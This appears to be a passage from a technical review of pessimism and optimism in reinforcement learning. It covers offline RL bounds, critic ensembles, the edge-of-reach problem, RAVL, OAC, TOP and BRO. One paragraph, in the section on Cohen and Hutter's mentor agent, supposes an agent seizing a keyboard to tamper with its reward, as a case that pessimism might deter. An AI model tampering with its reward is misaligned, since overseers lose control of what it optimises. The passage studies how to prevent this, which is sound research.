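Policy-centric pessimism picks x, which has the better worst case. Value-centric pessimism picks function 2, which has the lower optimum, and then takes y. Choosing x leads to a loss of only 0.02 if function 2 is correct, while choosing y leads to a loss of 1, the largest possible in this example, if function 1 is correct.

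The value-centric rule fails because it doesn't satisfy step 1 of the general argument. The 0.51 is a lower bound on the value of the *best* action, but not on the value of y, which could be 0. Researchers use the rule anyway because their candidate functions often give only the value of an action followed by the best possible choices, not what an arbitrary policy would earn.

Liu and colleagues proved that this missing information can make learning very slow even when the other assumptions hold. In their construction, an agent first chooses between two actions that each give a reward of 1 about half the time, but one has a slightly higher probability of doing so, by Δ. That action leads to state B and the other to state A, each through one of many intermediate states. The only recorded action gives a reward of 1 in B and 0 in A. One of the unrecorded actions in A would also give 1, but another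 could give −2.

The agent should go to B and take the recorded action there. But A and B have the same *optimal* value, so none of the candidate functions shows which first action leads to B. The agent can find out either from the small difference Δ in first rewards, which takes on the order of 1/Δ² samples, or by finding the same intermediate state in two separate records, which takes on the order of √S samples when there are S states. With Δ = 0.01 and 100 million states, either method takes about 10,000 samples. Until then, the agent has to guess, and it loses about 0.5 on average.

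The candidate functions in this example include the optimal Q-values and are complete, and the data cover the optimal policy with a ratio of at most 2. The example does not contradict the guarantee from Xie's group, which requires the candidates to include the true Q-values of every policy under consideration. Those policies would include the one that takes the recorded action everywhere, and its Q-values differ between A and B.

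Liu's group also found conditions that make learning efficient again, such as a clear gap between the best and second-best actions or a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. For learning with such a penalty, they proved the first bound on how much data CQL needs when it doesn't store values in a table.

### Why a handful of trained networks is not enough

Ensembles of neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions behind these guarantees. Suppose L overvalues the chosen policy by v, and the optimizer finds a policy whose L is o below the highest possible. The general argument then gives

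J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π) − L(π) + v + o.

The agent searches for policies with a high L, so it tends to find those with a large v. If L is a separate 99% lower bound for each of 1,000 policies, it will be too high for about ten of them. The theoretical methods avoid this by widening their margins until all the bounds hold at once, which is why log|Π| appears in the formula. An ensemble makes no such adjustment. If ten critics have independent errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten will overvalue an action one time in 1,024, so the ensemble minimum will be too high for about ten of every 10,000 unseen actions. Errors that the critics share make this more common.

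The theory also takes the minimum over *every* function that fits the data, whereas an ensemble contains only a few of them. Suppose values are a linear function of 100 features. Ten critics can differ along at most nine independent directions, so they agree exactly along at least 91, whether or not the data constrain values along them.

Training also fits each critic to its targets as closely as possible, rather than searching for the most pessimistic function. The guarantee depends on that function, which may fit slightly worse and give a much lower value. RAMBO does search for a pessimistic model, but gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the worst one.

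A larger network won't necessarily help. It is more likely to represent the true values, but it can also represent new functions whose targets it cannot represent, so completeness may fail. Jiang and Xie also describe a classic result in which repeated fitting to targets diverges even with infinite data, exact optimization and a one-parameter linear function that can represent the true values.

Finding the best policy for L is a separate problem. Xie and colleagues' practical algorithm alternates between finding the lowest value function for the current policy and making actions with higher values more likely. It can run on any problem where the lowest function is easy to find, such as one with linear values. With neural networks, finding that function is a hard optimization problem, and the algorithm must also store every earlier value function. A published deep-learning version uses ordinary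 target updates instead, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The theory for both PEVI and Xie's algorithm also assumes that the agent can choose its actions in each state separately. An actor network uses the same parameters for every state, so improving its action in one state can make it worse in another. Jiang and Xie say that handling such policies efficiently is an open problem.

The guarantee is weak if the data cover no good policy, even when everything else works. Coverage can be better than the visit counts indicate, though. If an action's value is a linear function of torque, recorded torques of 1 and 2 are enough to predict the value of a torque of 3, even though its coverage ratio is infinite. There is no comparable formula for how far a neural network can extrapolate, so the case for SAC-N and similar methods rests on their experimental results rather than on these theorems.

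### An agent that can ask a mentor

An agent that learns while acting can collect the data it lacks, but pessimism discourages it from trying unfamiliar actions. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) solve this problem in theory by giving the agent a mentor, such as a human, who can act on its behalf.

The agent starts with a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from the entire history so far. It gives each model a probability and updates these probabilities as it learns. To plan, it takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value among them. Values range from 0 to 1. Suppose it has four models and two policies:

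| World-model | Probability | Familiar route | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers only the first two models and takes the new route. With β = 0.95, it also considers the third, so it takes the familiar route. With β = 0.98, it considers all four, and both routes have a worst-case value of 0. In that case it always defers to the mentor.

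The agent also defers when the mentor might do much better. At each step, it draws a world-model and a model of the mentor's behaviour according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would earn if both were correct. It defers if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose its worst-case value is 0.5, the mentor's calculated value is 0.8, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with a 15% probability.

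The mentor prevents paralysis by generating evidence that the agent would not collect on its own. If world-model 4 predicts a reward of 0 for the mentor's action and the action earns any reward, the agent rules that model out. The familiar route then has a worst-case value of 0.5, and the agent can act again. Because the random amount can be arbitrarily small, the agent keeps asking the mentor occasionally as long as the mentor seems to have an advantage.

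Cohen and Hutter proved three main results, assuming that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models and that true rewards always stay above some positive minimum:

- The value of the agent's policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's.
- The probability of asking the mentor approaches zero.
- With β close enough to 1, the agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor takes the action that causes it.

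The third result holds even if the designers can't define the event they want to avoid. For any such event, there is a possible world-model identical to the true one, except that all rewards are 0 after the event. Before the event, no observation can distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the altered model in the ensemble it plans with. Causing the event therefore has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent chooses something else or defers.

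The altered model must itself be in the agent's set, so the result covers only events that are simple enough to compute for the set to include it. The probability that the agent respects the precedent for its whole lifetime is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c · w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the altered model's probability relative to it. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. If the mentor acts for long enough at the start to raise w to 0.5, then β = 0.99995 is sufficient.

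The agent can still outperform the mentor. In one example, a mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5. However high β is, the agent chooses the better action more than half the time in the long run.

Cohen and Hutter also argue informally that such pessimism could discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. Suppose that in one world-model, reward is whatever number someone types on a keyboard, and in another, it reflects how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent considers both models, so it assigns seizing the keyboard a value no higher than the second model predicts.

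These results apply to an idealized agent, since updating the probabilities of so many models is infeasible except in very simple cases. The performance results also don't establish how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level. The protection against new events depends on the mentor, who could cause a disaster that the agent would have avoided. It also applies to beneficial events as well as harmful ones, so a very high β can stop the agent from making a useful discovery on its own.

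## When the penalty fixes a different problem from the one it was built for

MOPO's guarantee allows a loss proportional to the dynamics model's estimated error. A better model should therefore need a smaller penalty and produce a better policy, and with a perfect model the agent should find the best policy without any penalty. But *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that performance collapsed on most tasks when such methods were given a perfect model.

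### Replacing the learned model with the true one

D4RL's robots are simulated, so Sims's group could use the simulator as the dynamics model. They kept everything else the same. Rollouts still started from recorded states and stopped after a few steps, and the group trained soft actor-critic on them with its usual two critics.

Under the true dynamics, every penalty on model uncertainty falls to zero. MOPO's does because the simulator is deterministic, so there is no noise to predict, and MOReL's and MOBILE's do because there is only one set of predictions, so there is no disagreement to penalize. The methods become the same algorithm, and one set of runs covers them all. The table compares those runs with MOBILE's normalized scores under a learned model. The last two columns are for RAVL, the group's own method, discussed below.

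| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
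| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

The score without a penalty fell below 20 on five of the nine datasets. Removing the penalty hardly lowered the score on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets, but the paper prints the same result for both (72.2, with a standard deviation of 4.1), so one of them may be a copying error.

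The decline also occurs when the model is only close to perfect. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, Sims and colleagues blended the learned model's predictions with the true ones in different proportions. MOPO failed as the blend approached the true predictions, even though they retuned its penalty weight.

### States that rollouts reach too late

With the true dynamics, the agent has no model errors to exploit. The remaining difference from online learning is that the agent trains on short pieces of experience that start from recorded states, instead of whole episodes.

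Each step of a rollout gives the critic a target for one state, and that target includes the critic's estimate for the next state. A five-step rollout passes through six states. The first five get their own targets, but the sixth state's value is only used to compute the fifth's target. This is usually harmless, because another rollout will reach the same state at an earlier step and train its value there. But some states are so far from the data that a policy can reach them on the last step of a rollout, and no policy can reach them sooner. Sims's group calls these states edge-of-reach.

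Suppose a robot moves along a corridor by at most 1 metre per step. The dataset contains positions from 0 to 10 metres, and rollouts last five steps. A rollout that starts at 7 metres may end at 12, but one that starts at 10 can pass through 12 on its second step, so the critic can still get a target there. No rollout can reach 15 metres before its last step. The critic's estimate at 15 metres is therefore used in the target for the step before, but no target ever corrects it.

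Suppose walking earns nothing, so every true value is 0, but the critic estimates a value of 20 at 15 metres. With γ = 0.99, the target at 14 metres is 19.8, and after five steps back the estimate at 10 metres is about 19. The policy learns to walk as far as it can, so more rollouts reach the state with the wrong value.

The error can also compound, because a network's estimates for neighbouring states move together. If raising the estimate at 14 metres by 1 also raises the one at 15 metres by 1.1, the next target at 14 metres rises by 0.99 × 1.1, or 1.089. Each rise is then 1.089 times the last, and after 100 rounds the rises are about 5,000 times as large as at the start.

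An error of ε in the value of the final state adds γ^(k−t) · ε to the estimate at step t of a k-step rollout. With γ = 0.99, 95% of the error reaches the starting state after five steps, but less than 1% would after 500, so longer rollouts are another possible fix.

Edge-of-reach states are a counterpart of unseen actions. A dynamics model lets the current policy take unseen actions, which gives them targets, but short rollouts leave some states without targets. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani (2020) had already argued in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* that an agent can go wrong by updating real states towards the values of simulated ones. They were concerned with inaccurate models, whereas the robot really could reach the states in Sims's test.

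### Correcting 0.4% of the states

To test this explanation, Sims and colleagues built a small environment in which a point moves on a plane and each action is added to the point's position. Rollouts started inside a central square and stopped after 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. The agent trained on the true dynamics.

Performance improved for about 25 rounds of training. The policy then began to aim at positions and actions it had not tried, and after about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states. Its estimated values grew without limit. The final policy headed for an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of the reward.

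The researchers then repeated the training but replaced the critic's estimates with the correct values at edge-of-reach states only. The replacement affected 0.4% of the states over the course of training, and the agent learned the task. The experiment is convincing because it changes only the suspected cause. But it cannot show how much damage such states do on D4RL, because the researchers designed the environment to contain them.

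### RAVL: pessimism about values inside a model

In practice, the correct values aren't available, so an agent needs another way to detect states where the critic has had no training. Reach-Aware Value Learning (RAVL) detects them by disagreement between critics. It drops the penalty on the dynamics model, trains every critic towards the shared minimum that SAC-N uses, and adds EDAC's term for making the critics' gradients less alike. Ten critics were enough on every D4RL dataset except Hopper's medium-expert data, which needed 30. In the small environment, the critics disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the version with corrected values.

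The two critics in the failed runs also used a shared minimum, but, as with SAC-N on Hopper, they were too few, or too alike, for that minimum to limit the untrained values.

RAVL and EDAC use the same minimum over critics, but it restrains the policy less in RAVL because the critics train on different data. If the driver's dataset contains only braking in some state, EDAC's critics get no target for swerving there, so the minimum discourages it. RAVL starts a rollout from that state, lets the current policy swerve, and trains all the critics on what the model predicts. Their estimates for swerving can then converge, in which case the minimum subtracts little from the action's value. The critics disagree mostly about states that appear only at the end of rollouts. A policy can therefore move far from the behaviour policy without a large penalty, as long as it stays in states that rollouts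 reach before their final step.

This freedom depends on an accurate model. If the model wrongly predicts that swerving is safe, every critic learns from that prediction, and they may all give swerving a similar value that is too high.

With learned models, RAVL averaged 77.3 over 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, compared with 76.0 for EDAC and 80.0 for MOBILE. Its advantage over EDAC came mainly from HalfCheetah, where it scored 78.7 to EDAC's 65.9 on the medium data and 74.9 to 61.3 on medium-replay. On Hopper's medium data, it scored 90.6 to EDAC's 101.6.

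RAVL's clearest advantage is that its average stayed about the same when the true model replaced the learned one. Sims's group retuned the strength of EDAC's term for the true dynamics. The other methods had no equivalent setting to adjust, because their penalties were zero and changing the weights would have had no effect. They could have used longer rollouts, the natural choice with a perfect model, but then the test would no longer have isolated the effect of cutting rollouts short.

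### Did the earlier penalties work by accident?

Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties on model uncertainty worked mainly by accident, because they kept policies away from edge-of-reach states. This conclusion goes further than the experiment with the true model, which proves that a second problem exists but not that it was the main one when earlier methods used learned models.

Part of the evidence comes from runs with a learned model and no penalty. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the critic's estimates grew beyond 10¹⁰, but the model's predicted rewards averaged 3.96 per step, the same as the true rewards for those steps. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 3.96 at every step forever is worth only 396. Predicted rewards would have had to be around 10⁸ per step to explain the critic's estimates. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, the model's rewards were slightly lower than the true ones.

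These figures rule out inflated rewards as the cause of the explosion. Model errors could still do harm once the explosion was under control, because an overestimate of 10% might then be enough to lead to a worse policy.

The link to the penalties is weaker. Sims's group compared MOPO's penalty with the variance among RAVL's critics and found correlations of 0.49 on Hopper's medium-replay data, 0.43 on Walker2d's medium-expert data and 0.27 on HalfCheetah's medium data. At these levels, one quantity accounts for only about 7% to 24% of the variation in the other. Some correlation would be likely anyway, because model errors and edge-of-reach states are both more common far from the data. So MOPO's penalty could have reduced the edge-of-reach problem, but it was a rough way to find the affected states.

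Some earlier results also show that short rollouts do not always lead to collapse. RAMBO without its adversary had no penalty and still did fairly well, perhaps because starting from a policy that imitates the data keeps many of its rollouts away from the edge.

The researchers point out that dynamics models for the main offline benchmarks are highly accurate, so edge-of-reach states matter more there than they might elsewhere. Their tests on tasks with camera images support this caution, because a penalty for disagreement between dynamics models improved the results there, and so they kept it. Adding the minimum of five critics raised the average score from 35.5 to 37.6, a small gain compared with the variation between seeds.

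### Later tests with shorter and longer rollouts

Ni, Derman and colleagues later varied the length of rollouts from learned models in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025). They trained an agent called NEUBAY without an uncertainty penalty, continuing each rollout until the models' disagreement exceeded a threshold taken from the recorded data. At the highest threshold, rollouts often ran for hundreds of steps. The table gives average normalized scores on D4RL's locomotion tasks and on NeoRL, which has narrower data for the same three robots.

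| Rollout stops when disagreement exceeds | D4RL, 12 datasets | NeoRL, 9 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| the highest value in the data | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| the 99.9th percentile | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| the 90th percentile | 22.5 | 16.7 |

Scores collapsed at lower thresholds, which keep only the predictions on which the models agree most closely. The critics' estimates also rose far above the returns the policies earned, as the edge-of-reach explanation predicts. If prediction errors were the main danger, lowering the threshold should have raised the scores. Part of the drop in scores may come from tuning, since the researchers had chosen the other settings for the highest threshold.

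Results from the same agent suggest that penalties can do more than contain untrained values. With long rollouts, a penalty for disagreement between the models raised the score on Hopper's medium data from 54.2 to 105.8. The value of the final state matters little after so many discounted steps, so the penalty was probably correcting for model errors. Across all 12 datasets, though, a moderate penalty barely changed the average score (80.4, compared with 80.1 without it), and the strongest penalty lowered it to 57.4.

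MOReL is another case in which the original explanation holds up. It used rollouts of up to 500 steps. According to Ni and colleagues, its HALT state makes this possible by removing the need for value estimates in uncertain regions. Without that state, its policies soon got worse in the real environment, even though long rollouts largely avoided the edge-of-reach problem. Ni's group also describes ADM-v2, a 2026 method whose rollouts span whole episodes. It still uses an uncertainty penalty, and its long rollouts helped most when that penalty was strong.

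### A perfect model in online learning

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, ran a similar test on MBPO, the online algorithm that MOPO is based on. Using one-step rollouts, MBPO matched or beat plain SAC on six tasks from OpenAI Gym, the collection that includes Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. MBPO learned nothing on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine.

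Here the true dynamics helped MBPO make progress on tasks where it had previously failed completely, though on four of the six tasks in this test it still did not learn consistently faster than SAC. The critics' errors were different too. With a learned model, many of their estimates were far too low, and the true dynamics made this underestimation much less severe.

The result may differ from Sims's partly because an online agent keeps adding new states to its data, so later rollouts can start from states that earlier ones couldn't reach. The models were also much less accurate. On the Gym tasks, prediction errors settled well below 25% of the size of the true outcome. They stayed above 25% on the Control Suite tasks where MBPO failed, and above 100% for that suite's hopper. Accurate models of D4RL's robots are therefore weak evidence that models of other robots will be accurate, even in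 the same simulator.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil attribute part of the remaining gap to networks losing their ability to learn during long training. Periodically resetting the actor and critics let MBPO outperform ordinary SAC on two tasks with a four-legged robot, but SAC with the same resets was better on most tasks.

Penalties do not reliably solve these problems either. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025) found the same failures in two methods related to MBPO that filter, penalize or reject uncertain predictions. Two changes to the algorithm, together called Fixing That Free Lunch, restored their performance.

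*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that model-based offline methods do poorly outside locomotion tasks, partly because researchers tuned them too closely to the usual benchmarks. The paper kept MOPO's settings for training and sampling the dynamics model but trained the policy with ReBRAC, which penalizes actions that differ from the recorded ones. This combination beat the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three.

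## Too much caution while the agent can still explore

An online agent can take an action to find out whether it is better than it looks, but the ensemble minimum can prevent this. Critics tend to disagree about actions they have little data on, which lowers the minimum. The agent then avoids those actions and never collects the data that would settle the disagreement. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019) call this pessimistic underexploration in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*.

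### A reward at the end of a corridor

Suppose a robot can rest at its charger for a reward of 0.1 per step, or walk down a corridor where the first four steps earn nothing and the fifth earns 10. With γ = 0.9, resting forever is worth 1, and walking to the end is worth 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.6. The robot has rested thousands of times but has never entered the corridor. Its two critics give these estimates:

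| | Critic 1 | Critic 2 | Minimum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Enter the corridor | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

An agent that uses the minimum chooses to rest, so it gathers more data about resting and none about the corridor. An optimistic agent, such as one that uses the maximum, treats the same disagreement as a reason to try the corridor. If the corridor turns out to be empty, the agent misses a few rewards of 0.1 and lowers its estimates of the corridor's value.

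Random exploration helps little when the reward is many steps away. If the robot steps forward by accident 10% of the time, it takes five such steps in a row once in 100,000 attempts. A partial visit can make matters worse. Suppose the robot takes one step, and the critics value going further at 0.4 and 2.2. With clipped double Q-learning, the target for entering the corridor is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Both critics train towards this target, so both come to rate entering as nearly worthless, though neither has been trained on any data from the far end.

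TD3's designers argued that underestimation does little harm, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes it as usually less dangerous than overestimation because it may only slow improvement. This is correct if the critics undervalue every action by the same amount. In the corridor, however, the action they undervalue is the best one, and the agent may never improve.

### Exploring with an upper bound

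In continuous control, the agent can get stuck on a false peak in the critics' minimum. SAC's actor samples actions from a bell-shaped distribution, which narrows around a peak as the actor climbs it. The agent then rarely tries the more distant actions that would reveal the error. The entropy bonus keeps the actions somewhat random but does not steer them toward useful ones. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the minimum in six randomly chosen states from SAC's training on Ant and found this pattern in one of them, but six states are too few to establish how often it occurs.

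They also point out that SAC samples equally on both sides of its average action. The policy has usually reached that average gradually from one side, so many of its samples repeat actions that earlier policies tried.

Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), changes the actions SAC takes while collecting data. It computes an upper bound,

mean estimate + β × standard deviation,

finds the direction in which this bound rises fastest at the policy's average action, and shifts the average that way without changing the spread. For estimates of 10 and 12 and the tuned β of 4.66, the upper bound is 15.66. A limit on how far the exploring policy may differ from the learned one sets the size of the shift. At the tuned setting, it is 6.86 of the policy's standard deviations, so the agent mostly tries actions that the learned policy would almost never sample.

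The critics still train on the minimum, so the upper bound affects them only through the data the agent collects. The actor is more cautious than SAC's. In the tuned version, it learns from the mean minus 3.65 standard deviations. In the example, that is 7.35, while SAC would use 10.

On the simulated humanoid, OAC scored 5,033 and SAC 4,586, and their 90% confidence intervals did not overlap. Ciosek's group had not tuned OAC on this task, though the two algorithms used slightly different update rates for their target networks. On the other robots, OAC did somewhat better on Ant, had the best final score on Hopper and tied on Walker2d, while the HalfCheetah results varied too much to draw a conclusion. When the group shifted the actions using the lower bound instead, performance dropped on the humanoid but changed little or not at all on the other robots.

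A later comparison weakens the humanoid result. Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021), in *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran both algorithms with default settings for one million steps. On the humanoid task, OAC scored 5,349 and SAC scored 5,315. OAC's lead on Ant was larger, at 4,761 to 3,421.

OAC also can't fix the second failure in the corridor. Once both critics have learned the target of 0.36, their estimates of the value of entering no longer differ, so an upper bound built from that difference is low too.

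### Letting a bandit choose the degree of caution

Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP), the method that Moskovitz and colleagues propose, varies the caution in the targets as well. Before each episode, it picks β from two values, −1 and 0, and trains both the critics and the actor on

mean estimate + β × spread.

The spread here is the gap between the two critics divided by √2. For estimates of 10 and 12, β = −1 gives 9.59, which is more pessimistic than taking the minimum, 10. Setting β = 0 gives the mean, 11, which the group calls optimistic because overestimation already biases it upwards.

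A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options works best, chooses β. After each episode, it takes the change in return since the previous episode, divides it by the probability of the option it chose, and adds a multiple of the result to that option's weight. A rise of 50 counts as 100 for an option with a probability of 0.5 and as 200 for one with a probability of 0.25, which makes up for the second option getting fewer trials. The change in return is a noisy signal of how well the latest β worked, because an episode's return also depends on everything the agent has learned so far.

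In runs with a fixed β, the mean did better on HalfCheetah and the pessimistic setting did better on Hopper. The bandit matched the better setting on each. On Ant, the bandit shifted toward pessimism for about half of training and then toward optimism, so the best setting may change during training on a single task.

TOP's critics also predict the distribution of returns, as TQC's do, so Moskovitz's group tested the distributional critics and the bandit separately. The table gives average returns over ten seeds after one million steps.

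| Robot | TD3 | TD3 with bandit | TD3 with return distributions | Both (TOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 12,477 | 11,170 | 13,144 |
| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,458 | 3,392 | 3,688 |
| Walker2d | 4,412 | 4,832 | 4,560 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 6,096 | 5,642 | 6,336 |
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,445 | 5,003 | 5,899 |

The bandit alone raised the return by 30% on HalfCheetah and 44% on Ant, but by only 1% to 10% on the others. The gain on Ant probably came from varying the caution rather than dropping it altogether, since TD3's return on that robot fell by about 80% when the minimum was removed.

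*Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues, 2024) further separates the two roles with a version of SAC that has one setting for caution in the critic and another for caution in the actor. The agent can therefore learn from cautious targets without choosing its actions cautiously.

### A single critic that beat the minimum on Atari

The most direct evidence that underestimation can be harmful comes from discrete SAC, a version of soft actor-critic that gives a probability to each of a fixed list of actions, such as joystick moves. In *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained it on the Atari games Frostbite and MsPacman, using either the minimum of two critics or a single critic. The agent scored much higher with the single critic, even though its value estimates rose above the true values,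 while those from the minimum stayed below them. The test covered only these two games, with three seeds each.

Zhou's group then replaced the minimum with the mean, limited how far one update could move an estimate, and added a penalty for sudden changes in the policy's entropy. These changes raised the average score after 10 million steps on 20 games from 151% to 220% of a human player's, and the median from 91% to 114%. The new version scored higher in 14 games, lower in five and the same in Pong. In a separate test on six games, using the mean and the update limit without the entropy penalty improved scores in five.

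But the full method scored lower than plain discrete SAC on both games that had shown the harm. It scored 646 against 4,806 on Frostbite, and 3,176 against 3,221 on MsPacman. The Frostbite result is hard to interpret, because the same paper shows the mean scoring well above the minimum on that game over 10 million steps.

*Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) instead attributes discrete SAC's poor scores to the entropy bonus in the critics' targets. With 18 actions, the usual target entropy is about 2.8. If the temperature is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the bonuses from later steps add about 28 to every estimate, which could easily obscure a rare reward of 1.

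Asad and colleagues removed the bonus from the targets but kept it in the actor's objective. This greatly improved discrete SAC across 20 Atari games, with five seeds each, without a second critic. The new version also outperformed Zhou's. So although the minimum can cause underestimation on Atari, it was probably not the main reason discrete SAC did badly.

### Sixty-four versions of soft actor-critic

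Most of these studies tested one remedy at a time, often on a handful of similar robots. Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, tested nine remedies in combination. They sorted them into three groups:

| Group | Remedies |
|---|---|
| Critic corrections | clipped double Q-learning, TOP, Generalized Pessimism Learning |
| Network regularization | layer normalization, spectral normalization, weight decay |
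| Preserving the ability to learn | periodic resets, a different activation function, a different optimizer |

Each version of SAC used one remedy or none from each group, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. The researchers ran every design on 14 tasks, at both two and 16 updates per time step, with ten seeds per setting, or nearly 18,000 runs in total. Seven tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, including making a humanoid and a dog walk and run. The other seven came from MetaWorld, where a robot arm hammers, pushes and moves objects.

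Nauman's group averaged each remedy's results over all the combinations that included it. On MetaWorld and on the Control Suite tasks other than the dog tasks, designs without a critic correction did better on average than designs with one, especially when they included another kind of remedy. Generalized Pessimism Learning, which had outperformed REDQ in its own paper, was the least reliable of the three corrections.

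The researchers measured overestimation by comparing the critics' estimates with returns from five rollouts of the current policy. Layer and spectral normalization reduced it more than any of the three critic corrections did.

Layer normalization rescales a layer's outputs to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input. If the layer has d outputs, they form a vector of length √d after rescaling (ignoring learned adjustments). With fixed final weights, this caps the critic's estimate, however unusual the action. Spectral normalization limits how much a layer can stretch its input. Both methods constrain how the critic extrapolates, whereas taking the minimum only chooses between two estimates that may both come from wild extrapolation.

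The pattern has exceptions. TOP did well on the Control Suite, unlike the other critic corrections. Layer normalization was essential for the Control Suite's dog tasks but did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalization worked best. Testing on only one suite would therefore have led to the wrong choice of network for the other.

The paper's conclusion describes clipped double Q-learning as effective for locomotion on the Control Suite and harmful on MetaWorld. This is inconsistent with its individual results, in which the rule also lowered scores on two of the locomotion tasks. Neither resets nor layer normalization undid the damage on the hopper, though other remedies did on the four-legged robot. The rule may have helped on some of the remaining locomotion tasks, but the averages do not support using it by default on such tasks.

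Overestimation may still be harmful. Outside the dog tasks, it was more strongly associated with low returns than any other quantity that Nauman and colleagues measured. On most MetaWorld tasks, however, the successful runs fell into two clusters, one with overestimates and one with underestimates of similar size. An agent can therefore perform well while moderately underestimating values, as TD3's designers expected.

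In all the main experiments, the agent received exact positions and speeds. In a small test with camera images and few updates, layer normalization raised the score from 75 to 116 on the hopper but lowered it from 173 to 88 on another task.

### Dropping the minimum from a larger critic

Several of the same researchers then built an algorithm without the minimum. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes BRO, a version of SAC with a critic of about five million parameters, roughly seven times the usual size. BRO uses layer normalization, weight decay and periodic resets, and makes ten updates per time step. Both the targets and the actor use the mean of two critics.

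BRO also explores with a second actor that only collects data. This actor maximizes the mean of the critics' estimates plus a multiple of their disagreement, and the algorithm reduces that multiple if the two actors differ too much. BRO reached at least 80% of the maximum score on 33 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 18 for a version of SAC that makes 32 updates per step.

The researchers put the minimum back into BRO and tested it on ten tasks, five from each suite, with ten seeds per task. Restoring the minimum was one of the three most damaging changes they made, along with shrinking the critic to the standard size and making only one update per step. Removing the optimistic actor lowered performance by about 10%.

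A small penalty can matter a great deal when the network already keeps its estimates from growing too large. With γ = 0.99, if the ensemble's minimum is 0.1 below its mean in every state, the estimates eventually fall by 9.9. Rewards in the Control Suite are at most 1 per step, so discounted returns cannot exceed 100, and this drop is about a tenth of that maximum.

Using the mean depends on a suitable critic network, though. The table compares three critic networks on the dog tasks. The rest of BRO was unchanged, so all three used the mean.

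| Critic network | Final return | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's, with layer normalization | 763.5 | 58 |
| With spectral normalization | 73.5 | 154 |
| Plain | 167 | 120,000 |

Apart from SAC's entropy bonus, true values can't exceed 100, so the plain network's estimates were more than 1,000 times too high. Dropping the minimum without controlling the network brought back the overestimation that the minimum was meant to prevent.

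The benefit of optimism also depends on the size of the critic. When BRO's critic had 26 million parameters, optimistic exploration no longer improved performance, and most of BRO's other components mattered less too.

### Where the minimum is still standard

Some researchers still use the minimum in continuous control. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) presents an algorithm that keeps clipped double Q-learning, with critics that predict return distributions. Its actor is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise. On three locomotion tasks, removing the minimum or replacing the distributions with single estimates clearly lowered performance, and doing both gave the worst results.

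*ADDQ* (2025) reports a similar result. Its method adjusts how much the target relies on a second critic's cross-check. On simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine, this method outperformed both a single critic and ordinary cross-checking, but all three performed far worse than taking the minimum. Ensemble Std (2026) also keeps the minimum in its targets.

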